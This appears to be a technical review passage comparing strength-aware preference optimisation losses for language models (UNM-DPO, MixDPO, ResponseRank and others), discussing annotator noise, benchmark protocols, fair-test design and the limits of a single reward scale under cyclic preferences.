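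Whether grades can distinguish these prompts depends on what annotators mean by "much better". If they use it when the perceived difference exceeds 2 units of reward, they call the better response "much better" with probability σ((2 − 2)/2) = 0.50 on the noisy prompt and σ((1 − 2)/1) = 0.27 on the quiet one. If they use it when the difference exceeds twice the prompt's noise scale, the probability is σ(1 − 2) = 0.27 on both. This second usage is closer to reporting confidence. Such grades can still help to estimate the ratio of gap to noise from fewer votes, but not the gap and the noise separately.

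With a fixed threshold c, many graded judgements of a single pair would be enough. Let P_A be the share of annotators who find A better by more than c, and P_B the share who find B better by more than c. Then

log( P_A/(1 − P_A) ) + log( P_B/(1 − P_B) ) = −2c/q.

On the noisy prompt with c = 2, the shares are 0.50 and 0.12, their log-odds are 0 and −2, and the formula gives q = 2. In practice, three to five judgements per pair are too few to estimate these shares, and annotators may change their threshold between prompts.

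### Where to put the noise scale

Khorasani and colleagues combine a noise scale for each prompt with a margin for each grade in a method called uncertainty-normalised margin DPO (UNM-DPO). A grade k of 1, 2 or 3 gets the margin τk, with τ = 1 in the main experiments. The method has two versions:

advantage-only: −log σ( d/q − τk )
whole-residual: −log σ( (d − τk)/q ).

The threshold for a grade is a multiple of the noise in the advantage-only loss and a fixed amount of reward in the whole-residual loss. For a grade of 2 on a prompt with q = 2, the gap must exceed 4 to pass the threshold in the advantage-only loss, but only 2 in the whole-residual loss. In the whole-residual loss, q affects only how sharply the loss reacts around the threshold.

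The table shows the population optimum when 70 per cent of annotators prefer A and every vote has a margin of 1.

| Noise scale q | No margin | Advantage-only | Whole-residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 2.86 | 2.18 |

Without a margin, dividing by q gives the correct gap if q is correct. Both UNM-DPO losses add a margin that is never negative, and any such margin exaggerates the gap. In the whole-residual loss, this exaggeration is proportionally largest on the least noisy prompts.

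With a single label per pair, neither loss has a finite optimum, and q works mostly as a weight on the prompt. At d = 0 and a grade of 2, the whole-residual loss pushes the gap up with a force of 1.96 when q = 0.5 but only 0.37 when q = 2. So prompts with a large q have the widest target gaps in theory but get the least training at the start. In a run of 150 updates, the length Khorasani and colleagues used for their main experiments, the weaker push may well matter more than the wider target.

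### Fitting the scale with pilot policies

Because most prompts have a single comparison, Khorasani and colleagues do not estimate q for each prompt separately. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot policies with strength-based margins and no noise scale, each on four of the groups. Every pilot then computes the reward gaps, written d̃ here, on the group it did not train on. From all these gaps the researchers fit one small network that predicts q from an embedding of the prompt, by minimising

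average of −log σ( (d̃ − τk)/q ) + 0.01 × average of (log q)².

They keep q between ½ and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts, and freeze the network before training the final policy.

This loss favours a larger q wherever a pilot's gap falls short of the margin, whatever the reason. The annotators may have been inconsistent, the task may have been hard for the pilot, or the grade may have been high. If a pilot's gap is 0.5 on two pairs, the label "much better" pushes log q up about seven times as strongly as "slightly better" does. So unless the pilots' gaps grow enough with the grade, the network will assign a larger q to strong preferences, as if they were noisy.

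Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that q recovers the noise in the annotations. In one of their examples, two prompts have pilot gaps that exceed the margin by the same 0.55, but the loss is lower if the two scales differ. They also prove that prompts with more variable response lengths can get larger scales, because the gap sums log-probabilities over all tokens. ULNM-DPO-WR, a length-normalised variant of the whole-residual method, removes this effect in the case they analyse by dividing each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens.

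The fitted scale does seem to help, since the length-normalised policy beat an otherwise identical one with q = 1 in 57.7 per cent of comparisons. But the benefit may have little to do with noise. In an earlier variant, Khorasani and colleagues trained networks to predict the spread of annotators' grades for each pair. On prompts left out of training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.015 with the actual spread, or 0.027 when the network was also given features of the responses. Policies trained with the prompt-based predictions as scales still beat DPO in 54.4 per cent of comparisons, close to the 55.9 per cent for policies with pilot-fitted scales.

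### When margins reveal the scale

Margins can, in principle, identify the noise scale q. Suppose we knew the exact score t = (gap − margin)/q for each comparison on a prompt. Khorasani and colleagues prove that these scores determine q and all the gaps unless each response can be given a single number such that every margin equals the winner's number minus the loser's.

Their example has three responses, with a preferred to b, b to c, and a to c. The gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps, so adding two scores and subtracting the third removes the gaps:

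t_ab + t_bc − t_ac = −(m_ab + m_bc − m_ac)/q.

If all three margins are 1 and the scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, the left side is −0.5 and the right side is −1/q, so the scale q must be 2 and the gaps are 1, 2 and 3. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, the right side is zero whatever the scale, so the scores cannot determine it. For example, scores of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 fit equally well with a scale of 2 and gaps of 1, 2 and 3, or a scale of 4 and gaps of 1, 3 and 4.

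Perfect grades on an evenly spaced scale would produce the margins 1, 1 and 2, with a one step better than b, b one step better than c, and a two steps better than c. Grades that measure quality consistently therefore can't determine the noise scale in this model, because that requires margins that don't add up. The condition also holds when one pair appears twice with different grades. The gap is the same both times, so q is the difference between the margins divided by the difference between the scores, with the sign reversed.

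Almost no training prompt meets the condition. Of the 6,765 prompts in the HelpSteer2 training data, 6,764 have one pair of responses and one has two pairs with no response in common, so none qualifies. HelpSteer3 has 22,756 prompts, of which 644 have more than one pair, but only 12 qualify. Eleven of these have the same pair with different grades, and one has a cycle like the example above. (The counts leave out one faulty record in each dataset that compares a response with itself.)

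Even for those 12 prompts, the data contain only the winner and the grade, not the scores. Khorasani and colleagues therefore say that the theorem describes the model and does not justify their estimator, and that their losses are not normalised ordinal likelihoods. An ordinal likelihood would divide both the reward gap and the category boundaries by q. Boundaries shared across prompts would then provide the fixed unit that votes lack, but if the boundaries could differ freely between prompts, the scale would again be undetermined.

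### Do stronger grades mean more agreement?

Khorasani and colleagues also tested whether grades predict agreement. For each pair in HelpSteer3 with at least three judgements, they held out one annotator's judgement and kept the case if all the others preferred the same response. They averaged the others' grades and checked whether the held-out annotator preferred that response too. The table shows the results on a tenth of the prompts.

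| Average grade of the other annotators | Votes | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35 |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100 |

The lowest and highest rows differ by 3.65 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.98 to 4.32), and the training part of the data gave a similar 4.20. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that strength labels carry relevant information, but not that the grades are evenly spaced or calibrated. Under Bradley–Terry, 96.35 per cent agreement implies a gap of 3.27 for a typical "slightly better", whereas UNM-DPO gives it a margin of 1. However, the audit overstates agreement because it requires the other annotators to be unanimous. Agreement of 100 per cent sets no upper limit on the gap, so the data can't show how far "better" is from "much better".

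The perfect agreement may also come from filtering. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept only three judgements per pair, no more than two points apart. An annotator can then oppose two unanimous colleagues only if all three grades are "slightly better", because any stronger grade would put opposing judgements at least three points apart. Agreement in the two lower rows of the table would then be 100 per cent by construction.

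The HelpSteer3 figures fit this explanation. The number of votes matches exactly if every pair in the audit has three judgements, with the 2,349 unanimous pairs giving three votes each and the 118 split pairs giving one each. All 118 disagreements are in the top row. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the filter raised the same measure from 0.489 to 0.843. If the HelpSteer3 curators used the same filter, only an audit of the discarded judgements could show how well grades predict agreement.

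Annotators agree much less when their judgements are not filtered. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. The paper also collects pairs where annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. These pairs, like the two jokes, combine a strong grade with disagreement.

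### MixDPO: a distribution of sensitivities

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model variation in preference strength without any strength labels. They borrow the mixed logit model from economics, in which people differ in how sharply they respond to a difference in value. Let L be the difference between the two responses in log(policy probability / reference probability), so that d = βL. MixDPO makes β random and minimises

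−log E_β[ σ(βL) ].

Training adjusts the distribution of β along with the policy. Imai and colleagues try a log-normal distribution, which they approximate with 16 random draws per update, and a gamma distribution, for which they derive a formula.

Every pair shares the same distribution, so two pairs with equal L have the same loss even if annotators felt strongly about one and hardly cared about the other. Taking the expectation only replaces the logistic curve with a flatter one, and the model is still scalar. Imai and colleagues say that MixDPO gives less weight to weakly expressed preferences, but the loss has no input that identifies them.

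The flatter curve makes the loss more tolerant of labels that contradict the policy. At L = −100, plain DPO with β = 0.1 gives the observed label a probability of 0.005 per cent. With MixDPO's initial gamma distribution, the probability is 1.6 per cent and the push on L is about a sixth as strong. The weaker push helps when the label is a mistake, but it reduces a minority's influence when the label records that minority's preference. Imai and colleagues designed the method partly to protect such groups.

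They trained two small models on PRISM and Community Alignment, which sample people with varied values, and on HH-RLHF, which they treat as more uniform. For 425 prompts per dataset, GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those the model gave before preference training. The table shows win rates in per cent, each with a standard error of roughly 2.4 points.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
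|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The abstract's 11.2-point gain is for the gamma version on PRISM with Pythia. On HH-RLHF the same version lost 11 and 17 points. Imai and colleagues write that the distribution of β narrows on this dataset and that MixDPO offers smaller gains, but if the distribution had only narrowed to the usual β, MixDPO should have matched DPO. The average β also fell on HH-RLHF, which lets the policy drift further from the reference and may explain the losses.

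The paper's appendix reports a second set of results for the same settings, in which the gamma version's lead on PRISM with Pythia is 5.3 points instead of 11.2. A log-normal distribution with fixed parameters scored 63.5, within the 61.0 to 65.0 range of the learned versions. The gain may therefore come from the flatter curve rather than from anything MixDPO learned about annotators.

Imai and colleagues also use the learned variance of β to compare datasets by how much preference strength varies within them. Halving every β would cut the variance to a quarter but leave the relative spread unchanged, so a dataset where β falls will look more uniform even if it is not. They acknowledge that MixDPO covers differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, but not disagreement about what quality is.

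### Annotators who use the scale differently

UNM-DPO attributes noise to the prompt and MixDPO doesn't attribute it to any particular source, but noise can also come from the annotator. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model with a parameter for each annotator's commitment. An annotator with a commitment of 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, and one with a commitment of 0 labels at random. If careless annotators labelled most of the prompts on one topic, a scale fitted to prompts would make that topic look inherently noisy.

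Annotators also differ in which grades they tend to use. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10 per cent of the time, while another did so 81 per cent of the time. If the margin is the difference between two scores, the same perceived difference in quality could produce a margin of 4 from someone who uses mostly 1 and 5, but no more than 2 from someone who stays between 2 and 4.

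Comparisons reduced this problem but did not remove it. Annotators' rankings were closer to the group's when they compared pairs than when they scored items one at a time, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 rather than 0.71 to 0.87. But the share of ties ranged from 0 to 25.7 per cent, and annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the group. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* interprets this as a sign that too many ties hide real differences.

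### ResponseRank: comparing strength only within groups

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to reproduce the order of comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, without giving any grade a fixed value. It ranks comparisons only within groups where a signal of strength should mean the same thing, such as all the comparisons by one annotator. The signal can be a stated grade, the agreement among annotators, or response time, with faster choices ranked as stronger.

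Let s₁ and s₂ be the reward differences between winner and loser in two comparisons, with the first the stronger preference. ResponseRank adds an artificial item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom of the ranking and applies the Plackett–Luce model, which picks the items in order from the top. The likelihood is

exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂)/(exp(s₂) + 1).

The item at zero pushes the model towards positive differences, so that winners get higher rewards than losers. When a group has only one comparison, the likelihood is σ(s), as in Bradley–Terry, so data without a strength signal can stay in the training set.

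At s₁ = s₂ = 0, the loss pushes the stronger preference up by 0.67 and the weaker one up by 0.17, whereas Bradley–Terry pushes each up by 0.50. At s₁ = s₂ = 1, the loss still pushes s₁ up by 0.58 but, unlike a margin loss, pulls s₂ down by 0.15. Both differences can still grow without limit as long as s₁ keeps growing faster.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on artificial data with simulated response times, where each group had its own typical speed. ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 per cent of the data to predict choices and reward differences as well as Bradley–Terry did with all of it. A method that converted response times directly into reward differences did worse than Bradley–Terry, because it treated a group's slow responses as evidence of weak preferences.

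They then trained reward models on MultiPref, repeating each experiment with 30 random seeds, and tested them on RewardBench 2. The signals differed widely in value:

| Signal used for ranking | Result compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear"), ranked within each annotator | 0.6 points higher (p = 0.41) |
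| Response time, ranked within each annotator | poor |

ResponseRank, with agreement as the signal, matched the final Bradley–Terry score using about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Response times failed as a signal, although Sawarni and colleagues derived theoretical gains from using them. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's response times are misleading because annotators also had to grade several qualities and write justifications. They attribute the small gain from stated strength to noise in the grades and to having too few annotators who used both grades often enough to give useful rankings.

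Some of the ranking loss's benefit does not depend on the signal. On held-out MultiPref pairs, even randomly ordered rankings beat Bradley–Terry trained for the same three epochs, apparently because the ranking loss limits overfitting. That advantage disappeared on RewardBench 2, where only informative signals helped.

Agreement among annotators is the most useful signal, and Bradley–Terry can already use it. If four people judge a pair, the share who prefer each response can serve as a soft target. The main comparison does not include a Bradley–Terry model trained this way, so the 3.0 points may come more from having four votes than from ranking them. Kaufmann and colleagues found that an individual's stated strength of preference, which most graded datasets were built to collect, added little they could distinguish from chance.

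## Strength-aware losses compared under one protocol

Papers that introduce a strength-based loss usually report that it beats plain DPO, but each uses its own models, data and tuning. Khorasani and colleagues retrained several of these methods in one codebase to compare them with their own, UNM-DPO. They used the same data, training length and judge for every method, though the comparison isn't independent.

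Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on HelpSteer3 for 150 updates of 128 pairs, covering about half of the 36,299 training pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model, scored each trained model's answers and those of a DPO model of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the method's answer scored higher than DPO's, with equal scores counting as half a win. The table gives results on 800 prompts, separate from the 500 used for tuning and the 400 used to compare variants, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

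| Method | Uses strength labels | Win rate, 1B | Win rate, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength-based margin | yes | 50.6 (47.2–53.9) | 54.8 (51.4–58.2) |
| ODPO | yes | 51.4 (47.9–54.8) | 52.8 (49.4–56.2) |
| MMPO | yes | 49.1 (45.8–52.4) | 45.8 (42.4–49.2) |
| γ-PO | no | 54.6 (51.3–57.9) | 49.8 (46.4–53.2) |
| MixDPO, log-normal | no | 49.4 (45.9–52.9) | 48.1 (44.8–51.4) |
| SimPO | no | 51.2 (47.7–54.8) | 58.9 (55.6–62.4) |
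| UNM-DPO, advantage-only | yes | 56.9 (53.6–60.3) | 53.3 (49.9–56.7) |
| UNM-DPO, whole-residual | yes | 55.9 (52.4–59.3) | 55.8 (52.4–59.2) |
| ULNM-DPO-WR (length-normalised) | yes | 61.5 (58.1–64.8) | 65.3 (62.0–68.6) |

Most of the published gains disappear when the losses are compared under one protocol. At 1B, none of the three earlier strength-based losses differs clearly from DPO. At 8B, the strength-based margin does better than DPO and MMPO does worse, but SimPO, which doesn't use strength labels, beats all three. ULNM-DPO-WR leads at both sizes. Its answers are on average no longer than DPO's, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain its lead.

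Khorasani and colleagues also trained the 1B model on HelpSteer2 and tested it on 224 prompts. For AlpacaEval, they used the 8B models trained on HelpSteer3, and GPT-4.1 judged their answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for length.

| Method | HelpSteer2, 1B: win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval, 8B: win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50 | 16.4 |
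| Strength-based margin | 52.2 (45.8–58.7) | 15.7 |
| ODPO | 49.3 (42.6–55.8) | 17.3 |
| MMPO | 51.6 (44.9–58.0) | 13.7 |
| γ-PO | 55.8 (49.3–62.3) | 14.8 |
| SimPO | 62.9 (56.7–69.2) | 15.3 |
| ULNM-DPO-WR | 64.7 (58.5–71.0) | 21.6 |

ULNM-DPO-WR again comes first on both tests, though its lead over SimPO on HelpSteer2 is well within the margin of error. SimPO beats DPO by a wide margin on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3 at 8B, where the Skywork model is the judge, but the same 8B model scores slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval.

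### How closely the baselines match the published methods

In some rows, the loss tested differs from the method the row is named after. Amini and colleagues' main ODPO experiments used the logarithm of a score difference as the offset, but Khorasani and colleagues subtract 0.75 times the grade in their ODPO row. They subtract the grade itself in their strength-based margin row, so the two rows use the same loss with different multipliers.

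For MMPO, the researchers set the target probability to σ(2.2k) for a grade of k, which gives 0.90, 0.988 and 0.999 for the three grades. The two stronger grades get almost the same hard label as in plain DPO, so this is a weak test of soft targets. The slope of 2.2 was the highest value they tried, and the best value for γ-PO was the lowest they tried, so a better setting for either method may lie outside the range tested. They did this tuning on the 1B model and acknowledge that they did not retune the baselines exhaustively. Their list of tuned settings has no entry for DPO, which ran at β = 0.05. This matters because a constant margin acts much like a smaller β.

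β-DPO, which adjusts β from batch to batch, shows how badly a method can do in another team's hands. Sun and colleagues found it slightly better than DPO, with an average score of 42.9 against 40.7 on Llama-3-8B. In the HelpSteer3 comparison it won only 24.5 per cent of comparisons with DPO at 1B and 8.7 per cent at 8B, where its answers were more than twice as long as DPO's. On HelpSteer2 it won 57.6 per cent. A method that is slightly better than DPO in one setting and nearly useless in another probably has an unstable setting or implementation, and its collapse says little about the idea behind it.

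### How much of a difference is noise

The γ-PO row incidentally gives a measure of noise. Khorasani and colleagues' code subtracts only the deviation of each pair's margin from the mean margin, not the full margin. With their settings (a mean of 0.02 and a regularisation coefficient of 10), that deviation can't exceed about 0.00004. The loss is therefore practically the same as plain DPO, and its win rate against DPO should be close to 50%.

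On the 800 prompts, however, this near-copy of DPO won 54.6 per cent of comparisons at 1B, with an interval that excludes 50. The same model won 47.3 per cent on the other 400 prompts. On AlpacaEval, the 8B version scored 1.6 points below DPO. The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the randomness of training, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of methods compared. The strength-based margin won 54.8 per cent at 8B, which is about as far from 50 as the near-copy's 54.6 per cent, so its result is weak evidence that the grades helped.

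The choice of prompts also affects many methods at once. At 8B, ten of the eleven methods did better on the 400 prompts than on the 800. All were compared with the same DPO answers, which were presumably weaker than usual on the smaller set. The difference between two methods on the same prompts is therefore more informative than either method's distance from 50.

All the main results come from a single random seed. Khorasani and colleagues retrained DPO and three earlier versions of their method with a second seed. The win rates moved by less than a point, but the average lead in reward score at least doubled for all three versions, in one case rising from 0.26 to 0.86.

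ULNM-DPO-WR's advantage looks too large and too consistent to be noise. When the researchers refitted its prompt scale under looser constraints and trained new policies, its win rates against DPO on the 800 prompts were 62.8 and 61.0 per cent at 1B, and 65.4 and 64.6 per cent at 8B. These runs shared a seed and a DPO opponent, so they are not full replications. A weak opponent probably does not explain the advantage, because the 8B DPO model beat the untrained starting model in 59.4 per cent of comparisons. ULNM-DPO-WR beat the same starting model in 70.1 per cent and SimPO in 62.9 per cent.

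### Separating strength from scale and length

ULNM-DPO-WR combines length normalisation, a margin based on preference strength and a noise scale for each prompt. The 8B runs test the effect of adding these parts to DPO.

| Parts added to DPO | 400 prompts | 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 16.4 |
| Margin | 58.1 | 54.8 | 15.7 |
| Margin and scale | 59.4 | 55.8 | 17.0 |
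| Margin and length normalisation | 62.0 | 56.6 | 17.8 |
| Margin, length normalisation and scale | 68.0 | 65.3 | 21.6 |

The largest gain comes from adding the scale to a length-normalised loss. Holding the scale constant cuts the win rate from 65.3 to 56.6 per cent, which is below SimPO's 58.9. Without length normalisation, the scale adds only about one point, but this comparison is inexact because that run used the scale from the 1B model.

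Learning a scale does not always help. In an early experiment, Khorasani and colleagues trained the scale and the policy together. Most reward gaps fell short of their margins, which pushed the scale close to its upper limit of 2 on nearly every prompt (the average was 1.99). The resulting policy won 52.6 per cent of comparisons with a constant-scale version, but the interval of 48.2 to 57.0 includes 50 per cent, which would mean no difference.

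None of the reported experiments sets the margin to zero. On HelpSteer2, whole-residual UNM-DPO had a win rate of 54.5 per cent with a margin multiplier of 0.5, 60.3 with 1 and 54.2 with 1.5. With 224 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the peak at 1 may be due to chance. The run with a multiplier of 1 also had the highest win rate of twelve combinations of loss, learning rate and training length, and doubling its learning rate lowered the win rate to 53.1 per cent.

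Setting the margin to zero in the final loss would not remove preference strength from the method either, because the grades also affect the pilot policies and the fitted scale. A proper control would repeat the whole procedure without grades. Until someone runs that control, we can't tell whether ULNM-DPO-WR's advantage comes from the grades, from different weights on different prompts, or from both.

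SimPO is a rough comparison for the constant-scale version of ULNM-DPO-WR. Both normalise for length, but SimPO uses one margin for every pair and drops the reference policy. On HelpSteer3, SimPO is one point behind on the 400 prompts and 2.4 points ahead on the 800. On AlpacaEval, the ULNM-DPO-WR version leads by 2.5 points. These runs give no clear sign that grades improve the margin once the loss normalises for length.

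The scale also requires extra training. At 8B, the five pilots took 1,133 updates in total, so the full method used more than eight times as many updates as DPO. The pilots can be reused for other variants and aren't needed once the final model is trained. However, their training covered every pair, whereas the DPO model's covered about half, so the scale could have carried some information from the remaining pairs into the final policy. A DPO run on the full dataset would be a useful control.

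### Evidence from other teams

Other comparisons are less favourable to new losses in general, although they do not test strength labels. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained twenty DPO variants on pairs generated from GSM8K's mathematics problems. Each variant had five runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Plain DPO solved 49.8 per cent of the test problems, and no variant did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. (The entry named ODPO is online DPO, not DPO with an offset.)

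The variants may still differ despite that result. The best of them, ORPO, scored 4.1 points above DPO and still missed the corrected threshold, so smaller improvements could easily have gone undetected. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs, so two runs of the same method would typically differ by about three points, which is as large as many of the gains that papers on new losses report.

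At the smaller model size, SimPO was the only significant outlier, 11.5 points below DPO. At 7 billion parameters it had the best score, 85.8 per cent against DPO's 83.9. Khorasani and colleagues' HelpSteer3 results also favour SimPO more at the larger size. The settings may partly explain SimPO's poor result at the smaller size. Li lists β = 0.1 for the experiments and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. If SimPO used that β, the winner's tokens would have to be 148 times as probable as the loser's, in geometric average, to reach the margin. The required ratio in Meng and colleagues' main experiments was at most 2.2.

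A separate team reports in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) that it could not reproduce SimPO's advantage and that well-tuned DPO won in all of its experiments. Because results conflict even for SimPO, one of the most widely tested alternatives to DPO, it is risky to accept a smaller gain for a strength-based loss on the evidence of a single paper.

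None of these comparisons includes DPO-RK, DPO-D, TODO or an ordinal DPO loss. Afsharrad and colleagues tested their ordinal likelihood only on reward models. Khorasani and colleagues removed the tied pairs from their training data, 2,160 from HelpSteer3 and 1,911 from HelpSteer2, which would have given a tie model a good deal of data to train on.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would use the same starting model, pairs, number of updates and amount of tuning for every loss, and would tune β as carefully for plain DPO as for the other losses. The compute used to train any pilots or reward models would be included in the comparison. Policies would also be compared at similar KL divergences from the reference, because a loss can appear to model preferences better merely by letting the policy move further. Using the same β for every loss does not ensure similar divergences.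 Khorasani and colleagues note that matching the size of length-normalised and ordinary reward gaps does not make the KL penalties equal.

The following runs would separate the possible sources of a gain.

| Run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| DPO with several values of β | whether a margin does more than change β |
| Constant margin with the same average as the strength-based margins | whether the margin has to vary |
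| Strength-based margin with the grades shuffled between pairs | whether the grades have to be on the right pairs |
| DPO with ties labelled both ways | whether ties help without a new likelihood |
| DPO-RK, DPO-D and ordinal DPO on the same pairs | whether a likelihood with more outcomes adds anything |

Shuffling the margins across pairs is the most direct test of whether preference strength matters. It keeps every winner and the same set of margins, but breaks the link between each margin and its pair. If performance does not fall, the grades were not the source of the gain. For a method like UNM-DPO, researchers would need to shuffle before training the pilots, so that the scale could not pick up the original grades.

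*PLC-DPO* (2026) offers a useful design for comparing losses on ties. Its stress test replaces between 5 and 30 per cent of UltraFeedback's training pairs with pairs that have equal scores, and randomly labels one response in each as the winner. The ties added at a lower rate remain in the data at every higher rate, and each method trains from scratch on the same split. The test covers DPO, PLC-DPO and RE-PO. Adding DPO-RK and DPO-D, with the ties marked as ties, would show how much their likelihoods help.

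Each method also needs several runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, about seven runs per method give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the 5 per cent significance level. Different seeds must also produce different runs. Li discovered after the first experiments that the seed had been passed incorrectly to the data sampler, which made supposedly different runs identical, and had to repeat some of them.

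Finally, the judge should be independent of the labels used in training, and at least some of the verdicts should come from people. Changing the judge and the prompts turned SimPO's lead over DPO into a small deficit. Win rates also don't measure whether the model has learned preference strength. To test that, researchers would need to check on new pairs whether larger reward gaps go with stronger human grades, and whether pairs that people call tied have gaps near zero.

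## Whether strength information overcomes the limits of a single reward scale

The losses in this family, from plain DPO to the ordinal likelihoods, all rely on a scalar model that gives each response a single number. Even perfect grades may therefore contain information that such a loss cannot use. Better experiments could show whether today's grades improve today's models, but they would not remove this more basic limit.

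### Preferences that run in a circle

Take three responses to one prompt and add up the gaps round the loop:

d(A, B) + d(B, C) + d(C, A) = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70 per cent of comparisons, and that annotators call every winner "much better". The three pairs have identical data, so each adds the same function of its gap to the loss. For plain DPO and the margin, soft-target, weighted, regression and ordinal losses, this function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. Three copies of a convex function, with gaps that must sum to zero, have their lowest total when every gap is zero. Grades change how steep the function is, but they don't move that minimum. (MixDPO's loss is not convex everywhere, but its gaps also have to sum to zero.)

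When all score gaps are zero, Bradley–Terry predicts an even split on every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for a model that predicts 70 per cent, and more data would not remove the difference. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* examines how closely score differences can approximate the true log-odds of preference. In this cycle, the true log-odds are 0.85 on every pair and the best approximation is 0.

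In an uneven cycle, a single reward scale must contradict at least one majority. If A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent and C beats A 60 per cent, plain DPO's optimal reward gaps are 0.69 for A over B, −0.14 for B over C and −0.55 for C over A. These gaps rank A first, C second and B last, which reverses the majorities for B over C and C over A. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, the optimal policy answers A more than 99 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of annotators prefer C to A.

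Grades can influence which majorities the model reverses. In the even cycle, suppose that votes between A and B have a weight of 3 and all other votes have a weight of 1. The reward gap of A over B is then 0.46 and the other two gaps are −0.23, so the model keeps the majority for A over B and reverses the other two.

General preference models avoid the problem by replacing the single reward with a separate probability for each ordered pair of responses. The only requirement is that the probabilities of A beating B and B beating A sum to one. These models can easily represent a cycle, but they leave no reward for the policy to maximise. One alternative target is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, note that Swamy and colleagues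 train towards such a policy, which social choice theorists call a minimax winner.

In the even cycle, that policy gives each response a probability of one third. In the uneven cycle, it gives A a probability of 2/7, B 1/7 and C 4/7. Against this mixture, A gains 0.4 × 1/7 against B and loses 0.1 × 4/7 against C. These cancel, so A wins exactly half the time, as do B and C. The policy chooses C most often, though Bradley–Terry ranks it second.

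An ordinary language model can follow this policy, which consists of just three probabilities. The obstacle is the loss used to train the model. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) similarly proves that an agent acting over many steps can behave optimally for a set of preferences even when no reward function captures the same goal.

### Evidence for cycles

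One reply is that most apparent cycles are noise. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one vote, the votes form a cycle a quarter of the time. Ordinary preference data can't show how common real cycles are, because a cycle needs three pairs of responses and most prompts have only one, as Khorasani and colleagues point out.

There is better evidence about language models' own choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare every pair among 50 items many times, varying the wording, the order of the items and their labels. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life.

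Chawla and colleagues then tested a condition that every scalar model with an increasing curve satisfies. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. GPT-OSS 20B violated this condition when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Across models and tasks, the violations were nearly always too large for noise around a single ordering to explain. They remained significant with the wording and order held fixed.

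This shows that cycles can be more than noise, but not that they are frequent. The condition is stricter than the absence of cycles, since win rates of 80, 80 and 70 per cent violate it even though A still beats C. With so many repeated comparisons, even small violations are statistically significant. Because the result concerns models, it applies most directly to datasets in which a language model compares pairs of responses.

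Chawla and colleagues explain the violations by supposing that each language model mixes several consistent orderings, and in many cases a mixture of Bradley–Terry models fitted the choices better than a single one. They interpret these orderings as different systems of value. The results on factual questions make that interpretation doubtful. Values have no bearing on which city is larger, yet describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took the equivalent of 4.9 orderings, compared with only 2.4 for the moral dilemmas.

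The mixture explanation is more natural for human data, where the votes come from different people. Suppose, as in Condorcet's voting paradox, that a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. No annotator's preferences are circular, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

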